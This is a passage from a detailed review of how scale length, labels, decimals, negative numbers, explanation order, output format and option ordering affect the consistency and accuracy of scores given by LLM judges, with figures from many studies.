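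Most judges repeated their coherence ratings less reliably than their yes-or-no answers, but the size of the gap varied greatly. GLM-5.2 gave the same answer on a second run for 91.0% of the statements but only 67.0% of the summaries, while Llama-3.3-70B did so for 100% and 99.2%. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as in the number of labels, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the scale.

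A second analysis in the same study avoids that problem. Rewording the instruction lowered agreement on coherence by an average of 18.1 percentage points beyond the judges' disagreement with themselves, across the 19 judges consistent enough to measure. The loss on factual correctness was 5.7 points. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the coherence ratings into two groups, high (4 and 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss on coherence fell to 7.4 points.

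The scores were merged after the judges had finished, so merging can't have made their judgements steadier. Nearly three fifths of the loss disappeared only because four boundaries between scores became one. Most of the original disagreements were differences of one point, and those that did not cross the boundary between 3 and 4 no longer counted. Bellibatlu and colleagues caution that splitting the scale at a different point would have removed a different share of the loss.

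### Three points against five and seven

No published experiment appears to have compared three-point and five-point scales over many repeated runs of the same prompts. The closest test, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, had seven models rate chatbot conversations for naturalness, coherence and engagingness on scales of three, five and seven points. Each prompt came in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms for a few words. The temperature was 0, so the study measured how stable the scores were under small changes to the prompt, not under repeated sampling.

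Averaged over the models and criteria, the reliability of the quality estimates was 0.80 with three points, 0.93 with five and 0.93 with seven. It was higher with five points than with three in all 21 combinations of model and criterion. Reliability varied more with seven points, from 0.81 to 0.97, than with five, from 0.90 to 0.95.

These figures measure how well a set of ratings separates good conversations from bad ones. Going from three points to five should improve that separation just by reducing rounding. The result is a strong argument against using three points to rank items, but it doesn't show whether a judge with three options changes its answer less often, as rounding suggests it would.

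In *PersistBench*, most of the apparent advantage of a five-point scale over a ten-point one came from using a measure that counted near misses as disagreements. Exact agreement among its three judges was two thirds lower with ten points than with five. When its developers grouped the scores into broader bands, agreement was 70% with five points and 63% with ten, a difference of two samples out of 30. However, agreement on the broader bands was lower with eight points (47%) and nine (43%) than with ten.

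*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compared models' answers with those of people in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs that includes ten-point questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable. The ten-point results were noisy and unstable, so Johnson reduced them to two categories. This puts a country where most people answer 1 in the same category as a country where most answer 4. The published results come from PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and the method calculates the probability of each set answer instead of sampling one. The instability is therefore better evidence about the effects of question wording and scoring than about variation between repeated runs.

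### How far scores move between scales

Changing the number of points on a scale can also shift scores, even if each scale is stable from run to run. To measure this shift, Jo and colleagues paired scales of 3, 5, 11 and 21 points that differed only in length, with the same format and the same treatment of negative numbers. They then compared the normalised scores that a model gave to the same text.

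| Scales compared | Average shift in normalised score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Whole numbers only | 0.128 | 21.5% |
| Decimals allowed | 0.068 | 14.9% |

Rounding explains part of the difference between the last two rows. If a judge had a fixed opinion of each text and rounded it to the nearest whole number on the scale, and the texts were spread evenly across the scale, the average shift over all pairs of scale lengths would be 0.087. If decimals were allowed, it would be zero. Rounding could therefore account for about two thirds of the 0.128 shift on the whole-number scales, but none of the 0.068 shift on the decimal scales, unless the models rounded their scores anyway.

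Run-to-run variability also adds to these shifts, but Jo and colleagues reported no repeated runs on the same scale to show how much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives a rough idea. A judge it lists as Luna, probably the GPT 5.6 Luna that Jo and colleagues also tested, gave the same score on a second run for 83.7% of 392 ratings on ordered scales. If each of the other ratings moved by one step on a five-point scale, the average shift would be about 0.04, more than half of 0.068.

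Other models are steadier. In the tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, which Jo and colleagues also used, repeated its coherence rating for 96.8% of summaries. If the remaining 3.2% of ratings each moved by one step, the average shift would be less than 0.01. But Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that judges repeat their ratings less often at the temperatures common in everyday use, and Jo and colleagues ran Qwen at a temperature of 1. Noise probably makes up a noticeable part of the shifts, and its share likely differs between models.

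Lee, Hong and Thorne measured agreement both between repeated runs on the same scale and between different scales. For GPT-4 Turbo, alpha between scores from 1 to 5 and scores from 1 to 10 was 0.942. Between repeated runs, it was 0.954 on one scale and 0.961 on the other, so switching scales added very little disagreement. For Llama-2 at a temperature of 0.1, alpha between runs was 0.951 on the five-point scale and 0.997 on the ten-point scale, but only 0.688 between the two scales. The low temperature made scores on each scale repeatable but did not bring the two scales into closer agreement.

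How often a change of scale alters a rating's category depends more on the task than on the model. In the study by Jo and colleagues, changing one feature of the scale moved 8 to 10% of film reviews to another sentiment category, 13 to 15% of news sentences to another political category, and 29 to 40% of comments to another toxicity level. The task accounted for 58.9% of the variation in these category changes, and the model for 1.3%. The high figures for toxicity come partly from scales with negative numbers.

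More reasoning helped about as little as the detailed rubric. Jo and colleagues reran three of the models at higher reasoning levels. Raising the level from lowest to highest cut the average shift between scale lengths by 0.006 and did not reliably reduce category changes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the share of texts that changed category rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

Once a scale is long, its length is only weakly related to instability. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score the same answers on thirteen ranges. They counted how many normalised scores differed from the score on a 0 to 5 scale by more than a tenth of the range. The following shares, calculated from their counts, are for the ordinary ranges that start at zero.

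| Range | Scores that differ from the 0 to 5 score by more than a tenth |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 10.2% |

Raising the top of the range from 10 to 1,000 barely changed the result, which fits the tendency of judges to use the same few values however many are available. The type of item made a larger difference than the length of the range. On a range from 0 to 10, 4.8% of the scores for mathematics answers differed by more than a tenth, compared with 20.0% for answers to prompts that set several explicit requirements. For those prompts, the judge must decide how much to lower the score for each failure.

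Differences of a few percentage points in this study are hard to interpret, because the paper gives two sets of results for what looks like the same comparison. When scores on a range of 0 to 5 are compared with scores on a range of 0.74 to 1.48, the share of large differences averages 23.2% over six benchmarks in one set and 16.0% in the other. On one benchmark of 500 open-ended prompts, the shares are 28.8% and 13.8%. Independent random changes to single scores would not produce so large a gap over 500 answers. Some other condition probably changed between the two analyses, such as the model version or a detail of the setup.

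In a study of grading scales, Li and colleagues found that models scored open-ended answers less consistently across ranges than moral judgements. Six models scored full benchmarks from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation across the three ranges averaged 0.958 for moral judgements and 0.740 for answers to open-ended questions from MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, it was 0.479 for Mistral-7B and 0.868 for Llama-3.3-70B. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so the lower figures include run-to-run variability.

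### Agreement with people on different ranges

To find out which scale gives better scores, Li and colleagues compared the models' scores with people's on all three ranges. Because they allowed fractions throughout, the experiment tests the effect of the size of the numbers, not of how many levels a rater can choose from. The table gives the intraclass correlation between people's and models' scores for each benchmark.

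| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Answers to open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

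The range from 0 to 5 did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Only 25 items came from each benchmark, so the two exceptions and some of the wins could easily be due to chance. The best range also differed by model. Mistral-7B agreed with people most on 0 to 100, at 0.643 compared with 0.596 on 0 to 5, while DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with them least on 0 to 100.

The poor result for 0 to 10 may have more to do with the people than with the models. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0 to 10 than on the other ranges. Among the six men, the intraclass correlation was 0.836 on 0 to 10, compared with 0.904 on 0 to 5 and 0.898 on 0 to 100. The six women were as consistent on 0 to 10 as on 0 to 5. Agreement between people and models was also lower on 0 to 10 than on 0 to 5, but the difference was larger for the men (0.751 against 0.839) than for the women (0.805 against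 0.831). A few people using the 0 to 10 scale unusually could explain much of the poor result.

Li and colleagues reran Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash at four temperatures each to check whether random sampling could explain their ranking of the ranges. The range from 0 to 5 ranked above 0 to 10 in all eight comparisons. But all eight used the same human scores, so anything odd about those scores would have affected every comparison.

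The reruns also show roughly how much a single result can vary. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0 to 100 range was 0.766, 0.768, 0.704 and 0.784 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1. These values show no clear trend, and their spread of 0.08 is larger than the difference between the best and worst ranges for all items. Averages over six models are more stable than one model's results, but the advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is only 0.013, which is too small to justify a general rule.

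*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, measured how well three judges matched human graders on its criteria. Macro-F1 averaged 0.73 with two grades and 0.55 with a third grade for partial credit. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

Much of this drop would occur even if the third grade were perfectly clear, because matching by luck is harder with more labels. When all labels are equally common, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. On a scale where guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, the judges' scores become 0.46 and 0.32. The judges matched people less well with three grades, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores. The comparison doesn't measure how much useful information a partial grade adds when the judge gets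 it right.

### What a short scale loses

In the study by Jo and colleagues, the tests with human labels show both a drawback and an apparent benefit of three-point scales. For the sentiment of film reviews, the rank correlation between the models' scores and the average human rating ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 across all scales and was lowest, at 0.87 to 0.90, on the three-point whole-number scales. Such a scale gives every positive review the same score, whether the reviewer mildly enjoyed the film or thought it a masterpiece. Twenty people had rated each review on a nine-point scale, so the human averages preserve distinctions that are lost with only three values.

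For political leaning, the shortest scale gave the best results. Measured against human labels of left, centre and right, average macro-F1 on the whole-number scales fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21. The method of comparison favours the short scale, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models judge political leaning more accurately with fewer options.

Jo and colleagues divided each scale into equal thirds to compare the scores with the labels. On a scale from −10 to 10, every score from −3 to 3 then counts as centre, including those for sentences that the model rates as slightly left-wing or right-wing. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model can only rate the same sentence as left, neutral or right. The models placed 44 to 67% of the sentences in the centre, depending on the scale, but only 19% had that label. A scale on which fewer mild cases count as centre will therefore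 look more accurate. Counting only scores close to zero as centre might improve the results on the long scale in the same way, but Jo and colleagues used equal thirds throughout.

The political labels are also a weak standard because they describe the outlet that published each sentence, and a right-leaning newspaper prints many sentences with no political slant. The sentiment labels come from people who rated the reviews directly, so the evidence that a three-point scale loses information is better than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

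Lost distinctions matter most when someone uses scores to choose between items. Wang and colleagues had judges score pairs of answers separately from 1 to 9, without explanations, and picked the answer with the higher score. When they used only each answer's most probable score, GPT-4o tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench and Llama-3.1-8B on 35%. In most of these ties, the judge's probabilities still favoured one answer. Choosing the answer with the higher mean score would have given 72% accuracy on GPT-4o's ties and 69% on Llama's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

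A longer scale did not reliably reduce ties. With 99 levels instead of nine, the share of ties fell to 24% for Llama but rose to 20% for GPT-4o. Accuracy over all pairs fell from 84.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 72.0% for Llama. A judge that gives most good answers 85 or 90 has about as many ties as one that gives them 8 out of 9.

The extra levels did help when Wang and colleagues recorded the mean of the score distribution, rounded to the nearest whole number, instead of the most probable score. Going from nine levels to 99 then reduced GPT-4o's ties from 16% to 3% and raised its accuracy from 85.2% to 86.5%. For Llama, ties fell from 26% to 7% and accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.5%. The mean can be a value that the judge almost never outputs, such as 87, so it can separate two answers even if the most probable score for both is 90.

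## Numbers, words, letters and decimals as outputs

A five-point scale can run from 1 to 5, from E to A, from i to v or from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All four have the same number of levels, so rounding should affect them equally. Scores can still differ between them because the model outputs the level as tokens, and some tokens are more probable than others regardless of the item being scored.

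### How a label can change a score

The news sentence from the first section has a score split between 3 and 4. Suppose letters replace the numbers, and the letter for the fourth level is so common in the model's training text that its logit rises by 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the mean score rises from 3.45 to 3.57, while the chance that two runs differ only falls from 55% to 53%. The clear 5 still gets the top level on 98.9% of runs, compared with 99.3% before. A bias towards one label therefore shifts the scores of borderline items without making them much less repeatable.

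An unfamiliar label could instead widen the spread of scores. If a model links "x4" to the fourth level less firmly than it links "4", the gaps between the logits shrink. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the temperature, which raised the chance of disagreement on the clear item from 1% to 18%. A change of labels can therefore cause a shift, a wider spread or both, and distinguishing these effects requires repeated runs with each set of labels.

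Some labels also take more than one token. If the model's vocabulary splits "iv" into "i" and "v", the model first outputs "i", which could also be the start of "i", "ii" or "iii". The probability of the whole label is the product of the probabilities at each step.

Labels also have associations. A is the best mark in school grades, but only the first option in a multiple-choice question. Researchers have used both conventions in scoring. Li and colleagues gave A to the best answers in their study of scoring bias, while Schwager and colleagues used A for "strongly disagree" and E for "strongly agree" in their personality questionnaires.

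### Letters and Roman numerals

Li and colleagues had five judges score answers from four collections, with 320 to 2,780 answers in each. The prompt described all five levels and asked for written feedback before the score. They then replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v and kept the descriptions the same. The table shows the share of scores that changed, giving the lowest and highest values among the four collections.

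| Judge | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18–20% | 16–23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18–26% | 18–25% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24–27% | 17–23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24–29% | 28–52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28–37% | 31–40% |

Most changes were small. The scores that changed moved by 1.0 to 1.3 points on average.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are steadier, but the pattern is uneven. The smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, changed its scores the most overall. With Roman numerals, however, Mistral-Small was about as steady as GPT-4o, and Qwen3-32B changed more than half of its scores on one collection. Newer models have superseded all five judges, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

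The flip rates in this study also include run-to-run variability. Except for Qwen3-8B, the distribution of scores changed little, so the increases and decreases must have largely cancelled out. A general preference for one label would have pushed scores towards that label. Changes in both directions could mean that the new labels raise some items' scores and lower others', but run-to-run variability would produce the same pattern. The label effect is therefore probably smaller than the flip rates in the table.

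The new labels also had little effect on accuracy. On the two collections with human scores, GPT-4o's rank correlation with those scores changed by less than 0.01, and Qwen3-8B's fell by 0.02 to 0.04. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o and letters helped DeepSeek-V3, but the gains were mostly below 0.02, and neither set of labels helped all five models. Li and colleagues suggest unconventional labels as a way to improve judges on the basis of these gains.

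The personality study by Schwager and colleagues gives better evidence of a real shift, because it did not rely on sampled answers. They compared five sets of symbols: 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, and x1 to x5. In most of the 13 models, changing the symbols or the task instruction changed the answers more than paraphrasing the question or the description of the character the model was playing. The Llama models were especially sensitive to the symbols, and the Qwen models to the instruction.

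For many questions, such neutral changes to the prompt explained more of the variation in answers than the choice among five quite different characters. But the Wasserstein distance also reflects changes in spread, so not all of this variation is a change in the average answer. All the models ran without reasoning, and the largest had 14 billion parameters.

### Words instead of numbers

Words can make the meaning of a level explicit to the model. A 2 on a four-point scale could mean "rather important" or "disagree", and the model has to refer to the prompt to determine which. If the model must write the phrase itself, the output includes the meaning.

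Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this difference with 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered on four-point scales, once with only the number of an option and once with its full text. Every model's answers changed significantly. The average effect was often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers (0.114 of the scale), so a researcher could mistake a format effect for a cultural difference.

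This is a shift in the answers, not a wider spread. Khan and colleagues averaged three runs at temperature 0 and used a permutation test to rule out chance. But they asked the models for their own views and gave them no text to score, so the answers may have shifted more easily than a judge's scores would.

A label that lets the model decline to choose can eliminate variation in its answers, even with sampling on. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the value of saving lives in pairs of countries, at a temperature of 1. When the five options included "No preference", the model chose it in every comparison. When they removed that option, the model's answers produced a ranking of countries. A middle level that reads "mixed or unclear" probably has a similar effect on a scale for judging texts, since the model can assign many borderline items to it.

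Evidence on whether words or numbers are more repeatable is thin. The five phrases that Lee, Hong and Thorne tested had a lower alpha across runs than the numbers 1 to 5. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models check answers to medical and scientific questions against individual criteria, repeating each judgement five times. Scores from 0 to 10 agreed more between repeats than "True" or "False" in seven of eight comparisons. This is evidence that two words are not always more repeatable than a long numerical scale, but it does not isolate the effect of words, because the outputs also differed in their number of levels and the researchers had to adapt their measure of agreement for numerical scores.

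### Favourite numbers and decimals

Models also output some numbers more often than others. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three recent open-weight models score 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and multiples of five made up 75% to 99.6% of the scores it gave.

Gondara and colleagues measured how many levels a judge effectively uses by dividing 1 by the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If a judge used ten scores equally often, that chance would be 10% and the result would be 10. Judges used the equivalent of 7 to 10 levels on the scale from 0 to 100, and 3 to 4 on the scale from 1 to 5. The longer scale offers twenty times as many numbers but only two to three times as many effective levels. Each judge scored each answer once, so the study does not show how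 often the scores would change on another run.

Allowing decimals gives a judge more numbers to choose from without changing the ends of the scale. When Jo and colleagues switched between whole numbers and decimals, the normalised score moved by 0.098 on average and 19.2% of texts changed category. The share that changed category stayed between 18% and 20% at every scale length, including the 21-point scale, where rounding to a whole number makes little difference. Rounding therefore cannot be the only cause, but the study had no repeated runs, so a shift caused by the format cannot be separated from run-to-run variability.

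In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, Thelwall (2025) had Gemma3 27B score the research quality of 2,780 journal articles from their titles and abstracts, running each prompt ten times. The scores used the four-point scale of the UK's national research assessment. When the prompt asked for 1, 2, 3 or 4 "or a value between", a rerun changed the score 29.3% of the time. The figure was 9.1% with half-points and 2.9% to 5.1% with comparable whole-number prompts.

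Decimals clearly widened the spread between runs here, at least as measured by exact agreement. But the whole-number scores were stable largely because they were nearly all the same. In one set, 2,643 of the 2,780 articles got a 3. The table compares how often the score of one article changes with how often two different articles get different scores. The second and third columns of figures are approximate because they are calculated from Thelwall's example score counts.

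| Scores allowed | Same article, two runs differ | Two different articles differ | Krippendorff's alpha, unordered labels | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 2.9–5.1% | 9% | 0.46–0.69 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Half-points | 9.1% | 54% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Any value between | 29.3% | 78% | 0.63 | 0.38 |

When we account for how much scores differ among articles, the free-decimal scale is about as reliable as the whole-number scale, and the half-point scale is more reliable than both. Alpha for unordered labels also counts a change from 2.7 to 2.75 as a full disagreement, so it probably understates the reliability of the decimal scores.

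The last column shows the rank correlation between one expert's scores and the model's scores averaged over ten runs. This correlation was highest for the prompt whose scores changed most often between runs. The most repeatable prompts, which told the model that it was scoring an article "based on the title and abstract", changed only 0.6 to 1.4% of scores between runs, but their correlations with the expert's scores were among the lowest, at 0.17 to 0.23.

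Decimals didn't help every model. For GPT-4.1 mini, prompts that invited fractions gave lower correlations than whole-number prompts, and the model rarely used fractions. Llama 4 Scout never gave a fractional overall score in more than 160,000 responses. Small differences in wording also mattered. Gemma3 gave decimals when the prompt allowed "a value between" but never when it allowed "a fraction".

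Decimals are riskier when the whole range is narrow. On a range from 0.3 to 0.7, a judge that stops at one decimal place has only five possible scores, each a quarter of the range apart. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's average normalised score was lower on this range than on 0 to 5 for all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 9.1 points out of 100. On the much more common range from 0 to 1, the averages were also lower than on 0 to 5 for all six, but by only 0.5 to 4.4 points. These drops look like a shift in scoring rather than run-to-run noise, because the averages cover hundreds of answers and all moved in the same direction.

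When an awkward range was widened, fewer of its scores differed substantially from the 0 to 5 scores. On ranges that started at 0.74, raising the top from 1.48 to 15.74 reduced the average share of scores that differed by more than a tenth of the range from 16.0% to 9.6%.

### Negative numbers

A scale from −5 to 5 has as many whole numbers as a scale from 0 to 10, but its negative numbers suggest that the quality being scored has an opposite. This suits political leaning, because left and right are opposites. Toxicity has no opposite, so a harmless comment naturally belongs at zero, which is the midpoint of the −5 to 5 scale rather than the bottom.

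Jo and colleagues found that adding or removing negative numbers changed the category of 20.3% of texts overall, with 24.4% changing on scales that allow decimals and 16.3% on whole-number scales. The whole-number prompts often included labels for levels between the ends and the midpoint, such as "slightly toxic". These labels may have made the signs easier to interpret, but the researchers did not test this separately.

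Most of the effect came from the toxicity ratings. As the first section described, models put about half of the comments in the top third of scales centred on zero, far more than on scales without negative numbers. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic", even though the prompt assigned the lowest score to non-toxic text.

A short calculation shows why that would have such a large effect. Let t be a comment's toxicity, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 10, the judge gives a score of 10t, which normalises to t. If it treats 0 as harmless on a scale from −5 to 5, it gives 5t, and the normalised score is

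(5t + 5) / 10 = 0.5 + t / 2

This exceeds two thirds as soon as t exceeds one third. A mildly toxic comment with t = 0.4 gets a 4 on the first scale and a 2 on the second, which normalise to 0.4 and 0.7. The comment moves from the middle category to the top one, although the judge's assessment is the same.

People's ratings shift in a similar way. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and others in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it was numbered from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10. The negative numbers made the low end seem to mean the opposite of the quality being rated rather than its absence.

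Negative numbers made much less difference when Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the quality of answers. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average for each of the six benchmarks was within 2 points out of 100 of its average on 0 to 5. Across all answers, 11.3% of individual scores differed by more than a tenth of the range, compared with 9.6% for 0 to 10. A bad answer can plausibly deserve a negative score, so the model may have been less likely to treat zero as the bottom of the scale. The evidence supports Jo and colleagues' advice to avoid negative numbers for a property that cannot fall below zero, but not a general rule against them.

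### Explaining before or after the score

A written explanation can influence the score only if the model writes it first, so the order of the two may matter.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested this with 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model. The judges rated how serious problems such as repetition and contradictions were in each set, from 1 (none) to 10 (severe). Each prompt asked for a JSON object with the score alone, the score then reasons, or reasons then the score, and was run ten times on every set. The table gives mean scores for three models, with standard deviations in brackets.

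| Output | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 4.03 (1.16) | 3.13 (1.10) | 6.74 (1.24) |
| Score, then reasons | 4.66 (1.15) | 3.26 (1.11) | 7.69 (1.06) |
| Reasons, then score | 5.78 (1.42) | 5.34 (1.22) | 7.54 (0.95) |

Putting the reasons before the score raised the mean score of the June version of GPT-4 by 2.1 points, nearly a quarter of the scale. The standard deviation changed much less, so the scores mainly shifted upward. In the November version, the order made almost no difference.

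For the June version of GPT-4, the mean was about the same whether the model gave reasons after the score or gave none. This makes sense, because the model writes the score before the reasons. But the November version's mean rose by almost a point when the prompt asked for reasons after the score. The cause must be the request itself, which told the model to "point out the issues" and was already in the prompt when the model scored the item.

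Reasons may have had such a large effect because the prompt's special instructions told the judge to give more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. A model that lists the problems first has more of them in its context when it picks a score. When Chen and colleagues removed these instructions in a test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between output orders shrank.

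In a newer test, Zhang and colleagues measured repeatability directly. Their judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, gave a true or false verdict before an explanation, after one, or without one. Verdicts were most repeatable without an explanation. This fits the variance formula in the first section, since a judge that writes no explanation cannot vary between explanations. But GPT-3.5's verdicts became less repeatable when Badshah and Sajjad asked for a single word, so this isn't a general rule.

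Judges that gave the verdict first also returned "true" more often than judges that explained first, whether or not the criterion was met. Verdict-first judges had the highest agreement with the majority verdict of three stronger models in five of eight settings, so explaining first did not reliably improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation can mislead a weak judge.

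In the fact-checking tests in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), explaining before giving a verdict raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. These figures do not show how many verdicts changed, because newly correct and newly incorrect verdicts cancel out. In a separate experiment by Khan and colleagues, five models chose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly shifted the average preference on three of the six values tested.

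Leaving out the explanation can also make a judge's scores for single answers agree less with its choices between pairs of answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared the two on an easier and a harder set of questions. Without explanations, they generally agreed less on the easier set. On the harder set, agreement often fell sharply for weaker models but held steady or rose for a few of the strongest. The comparison measures agreement between two ways of asking, so it does not show whether either becomes less repeatable.

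The order of the fields should matter less for models that reason before the visible answer, because the judge has already considered the item when it starts writing. This reasoning may not make the scores more accurate, however. When Verma and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the judge QwQ-32B, its average agreement with the correct scores changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### JSON and other fixed formats

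Many services can force a model's output to follow a set structure, usually JSON with named fields. This prevents the parsing errors that Lau found in scores from commercial models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of judges that choose between two answers, parsing failed for about 24% of verdicts in free text and almost none in enforced JSON. The study's earlier free-text tests had shown similar variation in the verdicts, so there is no sign that enforcing JSON made them more consistent.

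Missing scores can be a serious problem without such a format. Thelwall's simplest prompts asked Gemma3 to score each article and write no words, but the model often began writing a review anyway, and a ten-token limit cut the review off before it reached a score. Depending on the wording, these prompts produced usable scores for only 161 to 1,931 of the 2,780 articles. The same articles tended to fail on all ten runs, so repeating the request did not supply the missing scores.

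A structured prompt can also change how accurate the scores are. In tests by Verma and colleagues, scores from a prompt that asked for a separate JSON entry for each criterion matched the correct scores 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points more often than scores from a free-form prompt. With a different judge and a different model producing the plans, the gain was 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, while the free-form prompt did slightly better on hard tasks. These differences in average accuracy imply that some scores shifted, but they do not measure the spread between runs. Listing the criteria separately may have helped as much as the JSON.

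Small details of the format can also shift scores. Chen and colleagues requested the score alone, using either a template with a placeholder for a whole number or an example in which the score was 5. The mean score from the GPT-4 Turbo preview was 6.74 with the template and 8.18 with the example. The mean was further from 5 with the example, so the example did not simply pull scores towards 5.

Forcing a judge to give its verdict in the first token can create a consistent position bias, which would look like stability in repeated runs. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers. Without a forced format, three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12 to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, reading a verdict from the first token anyway returned whichever answer came first in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B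 and Phi-3.5-mini, this affected fewer than 3% of pairs. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge starts with a verdict when it isn't forced to.

The same concern applies to any method that reads score probabilities at a fixed position, including the one Schwager and colleagues used. Most of their models gave 10 to 15% of the probability to tokens that were not valid answers, and the two larger Ministral models gave more than 30%. The researchers discarded this probability and rescaled the rest. But even a model that follows the answer format almost perfectly can shift its answers when the symbols or instructions change. The two largest Qwen3 models gave less than 2.2% to invalid tokens, yet the average distance between their answers to equivalent prompts was about 0.6 points on the five-point scale.

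## Reversing or shuffling the options

When a prompt spells out what each score means, the judge picks from a list of options, as in a multiple-choice test. Language models are known to show position bias in such tests, which means they tend to choose an option because of its place in the list. Researchers who have a judge pick the better of two answers often guard against this by asking twice, with the answers swapped. A judge that scores one answer at a time has no answers to swap, but position bias may still affect its scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the levels of the scale also come in an order.

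### How a place in the list can pull a score

Suppose a judge favours options near the end of a list, so that each step down the list adds 0.3 to an option's logit. The split news sentence from the first section has a logit of 4 for a score of 3 and a logit of 3.8 for a score of 4. If the prompt lists the scores from 1 to 5, the logit for 4 rises by 0.3 relative to the logit for 3, and the mean score at a temperature of 1 is 3.56. If the prompt lists them from 5 to 1, the logit for 4 falls by 0.3 relative to the logit for 3, and the mean is 3.34. At temperature zero, the sentence gets a 4 with the first list and a 3 with the second. The plainly far-right sentence gets a 5 with both lists, because its highest logit is 5 above the next.

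When the options are listed in the usual ascending order, a judge that favours late options is too generous, and one that favours early options is too strict. Two such judges would disagree about borderline items even if they assessed the content in the same way. Repeating the prompt does not reveal this bias, because the order is the same on every run. Looking at the scores does not reveal it either. If a judge gives 60% of answers a 4, the answers may be good, or the judge may favour the fourth position.

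### Reversing the list and renumbering the levels

"Reversing the scale" can mean several things, and they test different abilities.

| Version | List in the prompt | Place of "excellent" | Number for "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 = poor … 5 = excellent | Last | 5 |
| List reversed | 5 = excellent … 1 = poor | First | 5 |
| Numbers reassigned, words stay | 5 = poor … 1 = excellent | Last | 1 |
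| Numbers reassigned, words move | 1 = excellent … 5 = poor | First | 1 |

Reversing the list of options changes only their positions, because a 5 still means "excellent". Reassigning the numbers so that 1 is the best score also tests whether the model follows an unfamiliar mapping. If the verbal labels change position as well, a change in the scores could come from the new order or the new mapping.

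The two causes should leave different traces. Position bias mostly moves borderline items by one step. A model that ignores a new mapping makes its largest errors at the ends of the scale. It writes 5 for an excellent answer, and the researcher, who converts each score x back to 6 − x, records a 1. A middling answer gets a 3 either way. If a judge ignores the mapping on a share q of its runs, an item with a normalised score of u will average

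(1 − q)u + q(1 − u) = u + q(1 − 2u)

With q at 10%, an item at 0.9 drops to 0.82 and an item at 0.1 rises to 0.18, so all items move towards 0.5.

### A rubric listed from best to worst

In their study of scoring bias, Li and colleagues reversed the list of five score levels without changing what each number meant. In another variant, they listed the levels in random order. They used the same five judges and four collections of answers as in their tests of letters and Roman numerals. These are the shares of scores that changed, from the lowest to the highest of the four collections.

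| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Listed at random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20–24% | 19–28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22–28% | 31–39% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26–33% | 23–33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26–34% | 26–33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32–46% | 34–37% |

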